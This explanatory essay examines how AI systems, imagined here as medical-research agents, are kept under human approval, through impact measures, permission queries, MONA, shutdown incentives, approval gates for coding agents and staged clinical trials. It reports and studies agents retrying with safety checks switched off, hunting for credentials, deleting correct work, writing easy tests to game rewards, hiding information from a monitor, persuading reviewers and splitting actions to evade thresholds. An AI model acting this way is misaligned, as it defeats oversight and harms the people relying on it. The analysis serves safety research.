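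A more general rule is that the AI must ask before doing anything irreversible, but this covers many harmless actions and misses some terrible ones. The AI would have to ask before using up a test tube of reagent, but it could run a painful trial on unwilling people without asking, as long as they later recovered.

The third possibility is to ask a human whenever an impact measure gives a high score. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, particularly when the task reward and the penalty conflict. Yudkowsky proposes something similar for a whole plan. The measure would list the plan's effects in order of size, so that the operators could review the largest before deciding.

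An impact measure is better used to trigger a request for human approval than as a penalty subtracted from the reward, because a trigger doesn't have to rank good and bad plans correctly as long as it brings both to a human's attention. In the earlier example, no penalty strength made the AI choose the consented trials once it could run forced experiments in a region without health records. But every plan except doing nothing had an impact of at least 45. If plans above 40 needed approval, they would all go to a human, who could easily see which one was acceptable. The cure would also score highly, but the AI would only have to ask about it, whereas a penalty would give it a reason to give up.

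But the threshold creates a new loophole. An AI that gains from not asking will look for a harmful plan that scores 39, or split one large action into many small ones. If each purchase of 1% of the world's supply of a drug ingredient stays below the threshold, the AI could buy all of it without asking. The trigger therefore has to apply to the AI's whole plan and to everything it has already done, added together. The designers could also require approval for any action that meets at least one of the three triggers, but the approvers would then get more requests.

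### Asking which side effects are allowed

An AI can ask a person for permission to change particular features of the world, so the person doesn't have to judge a complete plan. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that sorts features into those it may change freely, those it must leave alone and those it doesn't know whether it may change. It treats the last group as forbidden until a person gives permission.

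In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet. Two slower routes each involve moving a box that might contain something fragile and then opening a door. The slowest route avoids all the boxes but still goes through the door. A third box and another door are on none of these routes. Whatever the owner allowed, the robot would gain nothing by moving that box or opening that door, so it has no reason to ask about them.

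To find the features worth asking about, the agent first works out which plan would be best if it could change every unknown feature. It then supposes that the owner forbids some or all of the changes in that plan, finds the next best plan, and repeats this until no new features appear. In the example, this leaves the carpet, two boxes and one door to ask about.

The agent may still have more questions than a busy person will answer. Zhang and colleagues let it ask once, about a limited number of features. It chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much better the agent could have done by asking about a different set of features of the same size.

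Suppose a laboratory AI may ask permission for two of three things: using up stored tissue samples, borrowing another team's scanner, and changing the volunteers' current medication. Without any permission, its study takes 12 months. It takes 6 months with the samples alone, 5 with the samples and the scanner, and 7 with the medication change alone. The scanner is useless without the samples.

| The AI asks about | Worst case for that question | Months lost |
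|---|---|---|
| Samples and scanner | People would allow only the medication change | 5 |
| Samples and medication | People would allow the samples and the scanner | 1 |
| Scanner and medication | People would allow the samples and the scanner | 7 |

The AI does best to ask about the samples and the medication, even though the fastest plan uses the scanner. An AI that just asked for everything its preferred plan needed would have no fallback if the people refused.

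Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. It always found a question with the lowest possible worst-case regret, and it needed much less computation than checking every question. Its advantage over a simpler method was largest when many carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few. A badly chosen question may leave the robot with a slower route, but it doesn't make the robot dangerous, because the robot still changes nothing without permission.

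A later paper by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers an agent that starts without a safe plan. The agent asks a human about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. Such a proof would be useful in medicine, since the AI could report that it can't continue without a change people have forbidden.

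This is a practical way to build up a list of permitted consequences, but it relies on strong assumptions. The agent needs a complete model of its surroundings and must be given a list of features. If nobody included "the drug can spread from one person to another" as a feature, the agent will never ask about it. The people it asks also have to know the right answer. That is easy for an owner asked whether she minds a dirty carpet, but a doctor may not know whether it is safe to suppress a particular gene.

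### Persuading the approver or getting round them

So far, the AI's goal has been to do what is best for people. If it is instead trained to maximise a reward, the approval requirement gives it new incentives, which depend on what it is rewarded for.

An AI that is rewarded for each approval benefits from making its proposals look good. Suppose it learns to describe bad trials so persuasively that the approver passes 85% of them, the same share as good ones. With the original 60% chance of a good trial, asking is now worth 0.6 × 0.85 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.85 × 20 = −1.7. The AI's approval rate has risen from 61% to 85%, but the people would be better off if it never proposed anything.

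An AI rewarded only for the cure has no incentive to consider the approver's opinion. Each refusal removes a chance of reward, so the AI gains by not asking, splitting the action into smaller ones, or using a helper that doesn't need permission. If it can't avoid the approver, it gains by deceiving them.

Designers might penalize an AI for deception and for blocking its off switch. Soares and colleagues consider this unsatisfactory, because the AI would still benefit from changing what its programmers believe. It would look for strange ways to do so that didn't fit the designers' definition of deception. They argue that nobody should build a machine that runs such a search, even if the search would fail. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. A better design would remove the AI's incentive to deceive.

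### Rewarding an action before anyone sees the result

Paul Christiano proposed such a design in *Approval directed agents*. Before each action, the AI estimates how highly a human would rate every available action, and it takes the one with the highest estimate. It has no separate goal, such as a cure, that the human could get in the way of. If the AI considered deceiving a patient, it would predict the human's disapproval and choose something else. The later essay *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* agrees that such an AI wouldn't lie to its supervisors if they didn't want it to, but warns that the idea sounds much simpler than it is.

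But Hugh can rate only what he understands. If he would approve a drug because he can't see that it damages the liver, Arthur will recommend it. As with an impact measure, such mistakes are more likely to affect the AI's choice when it searches more options.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method for language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards as well as the immediate one, so an AI can learn to do something now that makes a later reward easier to get. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement. If r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, the AI learns to maximise

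r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The overseer bases approval on how useful they expect the action to be for the rest of the task. The AI can still carry out long plans, but it learns only steps that make sense to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. When trained with MONA, the model received the same rewards for each step and wrote better programs, although its measured reward was lower. A medical AI that chose how to measure a drug's success and then designed the drug would have the same incentive to choose an easy measure.

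In another experiment, an AI learned to get information past a monitor. The model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from its summary. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't notice. The model trained with MONA didn't use nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

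Farquhar and colleagues prove that the method removes the incentive to influence later rewards, but the AI still has an incentive to manipulate the person who approves its current action. The persuasive trial proposal would therefore still earn reward. The method also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that simply contains the expected answers. But people may find it easier to check one proposal than a long series of actions that prepare for one another.

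The approval also has to come before the result. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based the approval on what a fixed copy of the model later decided, and the hidden hints came back. For a medical AI, this means doctors could reward a trial proposal for its scientific merits but not for its outcome. They could still use the outcome to decide whether to give patients the drug.

This restriction could make a cure harder to find. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An AI trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. For the same reason, it would be unlikely to find a treatment that works in a way no doctor understands. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They intend it for much more capable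 ones, where an incomprehensible plan is more dangerous.

### An AI that accepts correction

Approval is useful only if the AI obeys a refusal and lets people change or stop it later. Soares and colleagues call such an AI corrigible. It must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or switch it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. Any new systems it builds must be corrigible too.

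Researchers have studied the simple case of an AI with a shutdown button. Suppose a medical AI expects to score 100 if it keeps working. If shutting down on command is worth 20, the AI has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 150, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a value of exactly 100 makes it indifferent, and the right value changes whenever the score it expects from working changes.

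A method called utility indifference adjusts the value automatically. Let N be the AI's score for its normal task and S its score for shutting down properly. If people don't press the button, the AI receives N. If they do, it receives S + f, where

f = E[N | button not pressed] − E[S | button pressed]

The AI's expected total is then the same in both cases, so it won't give up anything to influence the button. It still shuts down when people press the button, because f doesn't depend on what the AI does afterwards.

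But Soares and colleagues found that the AI wouldn't give up anything to keep the shutdown button working either. If it built laboratory robots, it wouldn't spend a second making them obey the shutdown command, because f would compensate it for their failure to stop.

The other failure is that the AI can gain by having the button pressed after a bad outcome. Suppose a trial has an even chance of success, which is worth 10, and failure is worth 0. If the AI just runs the trial, it expects 5. Suppose it first builds a device that presses the button whenever the trial fails. The button then stays unpressed only if the trial succeeds, so the expected score without a press is 10. Since f raises the score after a press to match, the AI expects 10 overall and prefers to build the device, even though the device does nothing for the patients. An AI that couldn't reach the button might plan to do something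 destructive after a failed trial so that people would press it.

None of the designs that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements, and they called the problem wide open. The AI in the off-switch game doesn't need its incentives balanced, because it has a positive reason to keep the switch, but that reason depends on its uncertainty about what the human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, since an AI that is too certain of what an irrational human wants has less reason to let her switch it off.

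*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports this. In its game, a human sends the AI a signal about her preferences, and the AI uses a learned model to estimate what she wants. It then acts, does nothing or defers to her. The AI never disables its off-switch if she is perfectly rational. If her rationality is limited, the AI keeps the switch only if it is uncertain, and even then it may disable it. The paper therefore advises against building AI systems on models that don't account for their own uncertainty.

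It leaves open what happens when the AI and the human interact repeatedly. A medical AI would make many requests and learn from each answer, so it could become more certain of what its approvers want. In the example with the fallible approver, it would no longer have an incentive to ask once it was more than about 91% sure that its trials were good. A long record of approved trials could make it that sure, and could also persuade the hospital to stop requiring approval.

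## How approval works with today's AI agents

A coding agent writes programs and runs commands on its user's computer, and it normally asks permission before running a command that could do damage. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came to approve 97% of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing human approval with an automatic check by default, as it explained in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

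Coding and office agents are a useful comparison for AI in medicine because they can also take irreversible actions. Approval protects people only if the agent stops to ask and the person answering notices what is wrong with the request.

### Written rules on side effects

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers two ways a model can do harm by accident. The model might misunderstand the task, so it should work out which actions depend on guesses about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. It might also understand the task but carry it out badly, for example by giving the wrong dose of a medicine. It should limit this harm by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within its bounds. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling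 their effects on the real world.

These rules leave the agent to judge when a gap in its instructions is serious enough to ask about. Like the AI in the off-switch game, it won't ask if it is confident but wrong.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check on Claude Code's actions. The check treats everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. If a user writes "clean up my branches" (separate versions of a program's code), the agent may not delete a whole batch of them, because the user may have meant only the versions on their own computer. More than twenty default rules also block actions such as destroying data, switching off logs, searching for passwords and bypassing safeguards on shared systems.

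This approach compares an action with what the user authorised, whereas an impact measure estimates how much the action changes. An agent told to cure a disease would therefore need no exemption for the cure itself. But "cure this disease" is as vague as "clean up my branches". It authorises the result without specifying which experiments the agent may run.

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

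Agents still do things nobody asked for. Anthropic has published examples adapted from its log of such incidents. A user told one agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer cluster, and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else. Another agent ran into a login error and, without asking, began searching for other credentials, which could have been meant for a different task. When a safety check blocked a third agent, the agent tried again with the check switched off.

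Anthropic calls an agent's behaviour overeager when the agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve. Russell's machine, which gives people tumours to speed up its trials, would be an extreme case. Agents can also misjudge how many people an action affects, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Anthropic's list of causes also includes agents that pursue goals of their own, though the company said at the time that it did not see this in practice.

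Newer models also sometimes act without authorisation. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that year that their agents had taken unsanctioned actions against outside organisations.

An agent can also do damage by trusting a person too much. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which a message falsely blamed the agent's finished work for a later problem. The agent had evidence that the work was sound but no way to disprove the accusation, so it should have left the work alone and asked for more information. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the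 site needed the certificate for secure connections and had no replacement, but deleted it anyway.

Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48% and the worst model in 60%. Claude Opus 5 did so in about 20%, and in nearly three fifths of those runs it had first cited evidence that supported the work. A laboratory agent could likewise destroy healthy cell cultures because a senior scientist wrongly blamed them for a failed experiment. Accepting correction is safest when it means stopping and riskier when it requires an irreversible action.

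### Training an agent to ask first

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tried to train small language models to ask before taking irreversible actions. They sorted an agent's tools into four groups: those that only calculate, those that read information, those that make changes someone can correct later, and those that do something nobody can undo. Sending an email belongs to the last group, since the recipients will have read it. The agent has to propose any action in that group and wait for the user to agree. A program then replays everything the agent did and counts the violations.

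Before training, the researchers' main model took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After training on correct examples, it took none. The researchers then gave it tools for an online shop, which it had never seen, and told it the same rules. The irreversible actions in the shop were paying, cancelling and refunding.

| Training | Irreversible shop actions without confirmation, in 547 tasks | Shop tasks completed |
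|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 74% |
| Correct examples | 24 | 83% |
| Correct examples, with each tool's effect stated in its description | 19 | 84% |
| Correct examples, including cases where no available tool fits | 64 | 74% |
| Correct examples, then pairs of good and bad actions | 5 | 67% |

Training made the model more useful in the shop but less likely to ask for confirmation. The model seems to have learned to ask before using the tools it knew, rather than before irreversible actions in general. Stating each tool's effect in its description helped so little that the difference could be due to chance. Training the model on actions to avoid reduced the number of unconfirmed actions, but all three methods the researchers tried also made it fail many more shop tasks. They concluded that the model learned mainly from good examples.

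The model also never learned to ask which of two people a user meant. When two contacts had the same first name, one trained version invited the wrong person to 22 of 45 meetings. In a hospital, an agent that made the same mistake could give one patient another's treatment.

These models are far smaller than those a laboratory would probably use for research, so the exact numbers may not apply to larger models. Even so, an agent that always asks for approval before giving a familiar drug may not ask before using a new device, and testing it only on familiar tools wouldn't reveal this.

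### A gate in front of irreversible actions

A rule can also be built into the software around the model. Mao and colleagues tested a gate that blocks each destructive action until the agent cites new evidence that someone can check, or until the user confirms a second time. Two models working in four different programs damaged correct work in 41.89% of runs without the gate and 11.91% with it, a reduction of about 72%.

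A written instruction that demanded the same kind of evidence did almost as well, at 13.15%. Unlike the instruction, the gate can stop the damage even after the agent has wrongly accepted the blame. But every accusation in the experiment was false, so blocking the agent was always right. The results don't show how often the gate would delay a justified correction, such as destroying a contaminated batch of a drug. The gate also opens when the user confirms, and a user who sincerely believes a false accusation may well confirm it.

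### How often people catch a dangerous request

Most requests in Claude Code are harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out how often people notice a bad request, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

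The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People refused 14% of all the commands but only six of the 116 that the check missed, or about 5%, so people and the check tended to miss the same ones. Together they would have stopped only 943 commands, or 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support a decision about its own product. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is consistent with the test results, but users chose their type of approval, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

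Hospital software causes similar fatigue by interrupting doctors with warnings about doses and drug interactions. Doctors dismiss many of these warnings, often rightly because they don't apply to the patient, but the habit becomes dangerous when a warning does matter. Doctors can also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. A doctor is more likely than a paid tester to know why a medical request is dangerous, but only if she reads it carefully.

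### Showing what a request adds up to

Even a careful reviewer can miss harm if the request shows only the agent's next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. An attacker's hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the individual invoices into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

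A medical agent could do the same with a file of trial results built from identifiable patient records. Or it could place several orders, each permitted on its own, for pieces of DNA that together make a dangerous virus.

Hossain and colleagues compared four ways of presenting requests to 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer saw one kind of display and judged six harmful and six harmless requests. The ordinary prompt gave a short description of the action. The second display added the action's exact details, such as which file the agent would send. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that an attachment came from individual invoices.

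| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect had a less certain benefit. After adjustment, it lowered approvals of harmful requests by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It also didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with either display.

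Refusing harmless requests matters more when harmful ones are rare. Half of the requests in the study were harmful. If only 10 in 1,000 were, and reviewers behaved as the volunteers did, those with the fullest display would stop about eight of the harmful requests and refuse about 140 of the 990 harmless ones. With the ordinary prompt, they would stop four or five and refuse about 83. Either way, they would refuse roughly 18 harmless requests for every harmful one they stopped. A laboratory couldn't work like that for long, so its reviewers would probably start approving more requests, including harmful ones.

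The summary of the combined effect that a reviewer sees also has to be correct. The researchers' monitoring program traced where each file came from and flagged 89.2% of the harmful steps in a separate test. When it couldn't see some of the agent's actions, it caught only 64% of the harms that built up over several steps, compared with 86% when it saw everything. A reviewer who relied on its summary would not be warned about the harms it missed.

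### Letting another AI approve

Claude Code's automatic check uses a second language model. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders only what the first flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

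In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to a program without agreeing to let it overwrite the program's history. Medical consent raises the same difficulty. A patient's consent to a blood test does not cover joining a drug trial, and consent to one trial does not cover the next.

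The check also can't reveal what a command will do if the harm is hidden in another program. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine command for clearing out temporary files before rebuilding a program. A settings file defines what the command does, so it deletes only those files in one project but deletes the program's source code in another. An approver who sees only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

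### Trying an action before allowing it

Wu and colleagues' solution is a system called Caper, which runs the command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace, disconnects the workspace from the internet and runs the command there. A separate language model then reads a short report of the effects. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

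The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool with hidden harmful code. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. The table compares the results when the approving model had different information.

| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | none |
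| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but it also led the approving model to block most of the harmless tasks, because the effects remained uncertain. Observing the effects let the model distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones. Approvers of a first trial in people have to rely on predictions, which is a serious problem for medicine. If they refuse whenever serious harm is possible, they will also refuse most of the drugs that would have worked.

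When Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code's automatic check on the same tasks, 62.7% of them ended in harm. That is much worse than you would expect from Anthropic's figures, but Wu's team designed the tasks to hide the harm from anyone who reads only the command. They also ran the check with an OpenAI model instead of one of Anthropic's.

Another system showed the agent what each command had changed and let it undo the change. The agent had to recognise the damage it had caused, and 35.3% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. An independent judge that ruled on each change before it became permanent did much better.

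Caper works because a computer can restore a saved workspace perfectly. This makes it a rare case where people can abort a plan, but only while the effects stay inside that workspace, and a patient can't be restored from a saved copy. A single trial run can also miss harm that appears later or only under certain conditions, and a harmful program might behave well when it detects that it is being tested. Wu and colleagues didn't test a program that did this.

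### Repeated and persuasive requests

A low error rate on each request can become a high one over many. With the fullest display in Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers approved 24.2% of harmful requests. If an agent makes five harmful requests and the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.242)⁵ = 0.75

or 75%. With the ordinary prompt it would be 98%. Mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since a reviewer who understands why one request is harmful may recognise the next. If reviewers always made the same decision on all five, the chance would stay at 24.2%. The true figure probably lies somewhere between.

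Repeated attempts give an agent more chances to get an overreaching action past an automatic check, which is a reason to limit them. Claude Code falls back on human approval after its automatic check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If the check misses 17% of overreaching actions and its mistakes are independent, an agent that makes three such attempts still has a 43% chance of getting at least one through.

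Adding a second reviewer would help if the two made different mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each approve 24.2% of harmful requests would both approve only 5.9% of them. The chance that at least one of five harmful requests gets approved would then fall from 75% to 26%. But the people and the automatic check in Anthropic's experiment tended to miss the same commands, so a second reviewer would probably add less protection than this.

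The agent may also persuade its reviewers. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Asking for a donation differs from asking a scientist to approve a trial, but given this result, it is unsafe to assume that experience in arguing with people would protect reviewers well enough.

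One defence is to keep the agent's arguments away from the approver. Claude Code's check reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic also let the check read the explanations and the results of earlier actions, it did worse on the cases of overreach. Hossain and colleagues' monitor also ignores the agent's account of what it has done.

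Someone approving medical research can only partly use this defence. She can check independently which compounds an agent has made and which tests it has run, but she also needs to know why it expects the drug to work. She can't judge a genuinely new idea without reading the agent's explanation, but reading it gives the agent a chance to persuade her.

### Approving a plan for medical research

The results on fatigue apply most directly to routine requests. A laboratory agent might ask hundreds of times to order a chemical or change the temperature of an incubator, and its supervisors would probably soon stop reading the requests. They may pay more attention to a plan for a whole study. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Some users presumably rejected a plan because they disliked it, so the figure doesn't show that users are good at spotting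 harmful plans. It does suggest that people should spend their time on plans and let an automatic check confirm that each step stays within the approved plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

Reviewers would also benefit from seeing a plan's overall effect, along with the records they need to judge it. A request to use stored blood samples, for instance, should include the exact wording of the donors' consent and a record of where the samples came from. Otherwise the reviewer has to remember or look up whether the donors agreed to this kind of research.

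But better displays can only show what somebody already knows. In these experiments, a person with enough time and access to the whole computer system could have worked out what each action would do. A doctor, however, can read everything written about a new drug and still not learn that it damages the liver, because nobody has found out yet. Finding out would take further tests, which the agent would need permission to run.

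The reviewers in these studies were also very different from a medical ethics committee. They were volunteers and paid testers who mostly decided within a minute, while a committee can take weeks, consult specialists and ask for changes. But none of the studies trained an agent on its reviewers' decisions. An agent that learned from years of approvals and refusals could become much better at writing plans that the committee would accept, and we can't tell from these studies whether the committee's extra time would make up for that.

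## How medical research stages approval

Several groups, including an ethics committee, must agree before a new drug reaches ordinary patients. If a medical AI found a promising compound, people would test it in stages, with a new decision before each one. The first stages expose very few people, which limits the harm even when the reviewers are wrong.

### The steps from laboratory to patient

Researchers first test a drug on cells and animals. These tests would catch an AI-designed compound that destroys the kidneys of rats, but they are much worse at finding harms that occur only in people and at predicting which drugs will work. The sponsor, which is the company or university developing the drug, decides whether the results justify a human trial. About 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed, according to Ruxandra Teslo's 2026 essay *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*.

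An ethics committee then reads the plan for the trial. Its members, who include doctors, scientists and people from outside medicine, judge whether the risks are reasonable and whether the volunteers will understand them. They would refuse to let Russell's machine give people tumours, but only if the machine submitted its plan to them.

In the United States, the sponsor must also apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and can start the trial after 30 days unless the agency objects. FDA specialists check the animal results, the proposed doses and how the sponsor makes the drug. They might notice that an AI has proposed a dangerous dose, but they work mostly from the sponsor's own data.

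Human trials usually have three phases. Phase I tests the drug in 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a dose they can tolerate. Phase II tests for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. After each phase, the sponsor decides whether to continue, and the ethics committee and regulator review the plan for the next. A drug that shrinks tumours without helping patients live longer could look good in phase II but would fail in phase III if the trial measured survival.

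In many large trials, an independent committee of doctors and statisticians reviews the results as they come in. It can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is doing harm, or if it works so well that withholding it from the comparison group would be wrong. If an AI analysed the same results and advised the sponsor to continue a harmful trial, the committee could still recommend stopping.

The regulator then decides whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular group of patients. After it licenses the drug, doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, and the regulator can add warnings or withdraw the drug. These reports are often the first chance to detect a harm that affects one patient in 50,000 or takes ten years to appear, and many people may have taken the drug by then.

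### Why the first groups are small

If a drug seriously harms a share p of the people who take it, the chance that at least one case appears among n people is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for three sizes of group.

| Share of people harmed | 30 people | 300 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
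| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

Suppose every reviewer wrongly approves a drug that kills one patient in 100. If a million patients took it at once, about 10,000 would die. If 30 people take it first, then 300, then 3,000, and the researchers stop after the first phase in which somebody dies, the expected number of deaths is

0.01 × (30 + 0.74 × 300 + 0.036 × 3,000) ≈ 3.6

Here 0.74 and 0.036 are the chances that the drug reaches the second and third groups without killing anyone. The researchers don't have to foresee the danger. They only have to notice a death and connect it with the drug, although this is difficult when the patients are already very ill. An impact penalty, by contrast, has to score the danger correctly before the AI acts.

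Staging gives patients much less protection from rare harms. A drug that kills one patient in 10,000 has about a 72% chance of getting through all three groups without killing anyone, and it would then kill about 100 of the next million patients.

The calculation also assumes that the harm appears before the next group starts and affects only the people who took the drug. If the drug causes cancer ten years later, all three phases may finish before anyone falls ill. If an AI designs a contagious virus to attack tumours, the first volunteer could infect people who never joined the trial, so a small first group would limit the damage only if the researchers could contain the virus.

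### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, doctors at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave six healthy volunteers the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that acts on the immune system. All six survived, but the Royal Statistical Society (2007) reported that they all had immune reactions with severe and in some cases long-term consequences. They went on life support, and one man lost his toes and some of his fingers, according to NZ Herald.

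The British government set up an expert group under Gordon Duff to find out what should change. According to Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*, the group concluded that the laboratory and animal studies had met regulatory requirements but had not predicted a safe dose. Another committee reading the same results would therefore probably have approved the trial too.

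Better evidence could have helped. After six months, a team of 20 researchers reproduced the reaction in human cells, so regulators could require such a test in future. The FDA (2026) has since issued a rule clarifying that sponsors can use human cells, computer models and other non-animal methods to support a first human trial. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless serious objections lead the agency to withdraw it. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) notes that animal studies may still be important for harms that involve several organs. The rule doesn't lower the standard of evidence, but one AI could now design a drug while another supplies part of the evidence that it is safe. If both learned from the same data, they could miss the same danger.

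Spacing out the doses would have helped even without better evidence. The doctors dosed all six men so close together that the first man's reaction came too late to protect the others. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reports that the expert group wanted only one person to receive the first dose in similar trials, followed by a wait long enough for any reaction to develop. A 2007 European guideline also called for an observation period between the first participants.

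Dosing one man at a time would probably have reduced the number injured by TGN1412 from six to one. If a drug injures half the people who take it, giving it to six people at once injures three on average. Giving it to one person at a time and stopping at the first injury injures about one. If a day between doses is long enough, this adds less than a week to a process that takes years. An AI that adjusted insulin doses for 10,000 patients could likewise change one patient's dose first and wait for the result.

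Applied Clinical Trials' *Trial catastrophe lends impetus reform* reports that the expert group also wanted independent specialists to advise regulators before they approved high-risk trials. Meanwhile, the British regulator, which had approved the trial, had also investigated the accident. BioWorld reported that a lawyer for the two most seriously affected men called the regulator's report "totally inadequate" and asked for an independent inquiry. A hospital would face the same conflict of interest if it investigated a harmful AI decision it had approved.

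### What the approval steps leave out

These rules apply to medical products and to research on people, so an AI could do serious harm before it needed approval under them. It could buy up the world's supply of a drug ingredient, break into a hospital's computers to copy patient records, or have an automated laboratory make a dangerous virus. Other laws cover some of these acts. Breaking into computers is a crime, and many countries require permits for dangerous microbes. But criminal law mostly punishes people afterwards, and no committee that reviews a drug trial supervises everything the AI did to prepare for it.

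The system also depends on sponsors reporting truthfully. Regulators can inspect laboratories and prosecute fraud, which gives people a strong reason to be honest. An AI has no career to lose and can't go to prison, so the threat of punishment can deter only the people responsible for it, who may not know what it has done. If the same AI runs the experiments, analyses the results and writes the application, it could leave out a failed experiment without anyone at the company noticing. The Duff group's proposal for an open database of adverse trial results would make such omissions easier to detect, but only for results that somebody outside the AI's control had recorded.

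In trials, researchers also look mainly for the effects they planned to measure. If an AI designed both a drug and its trial, it could choose a measure on which the drug would easily do well, much as the model in the MONA experiments wrote easy tests for its own programs. An experienced regulator might object to an obviously weak measure, but would find it harder to object to one that seemed reasonable but missed the drug's worst effect.

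### What regulators ask of AI

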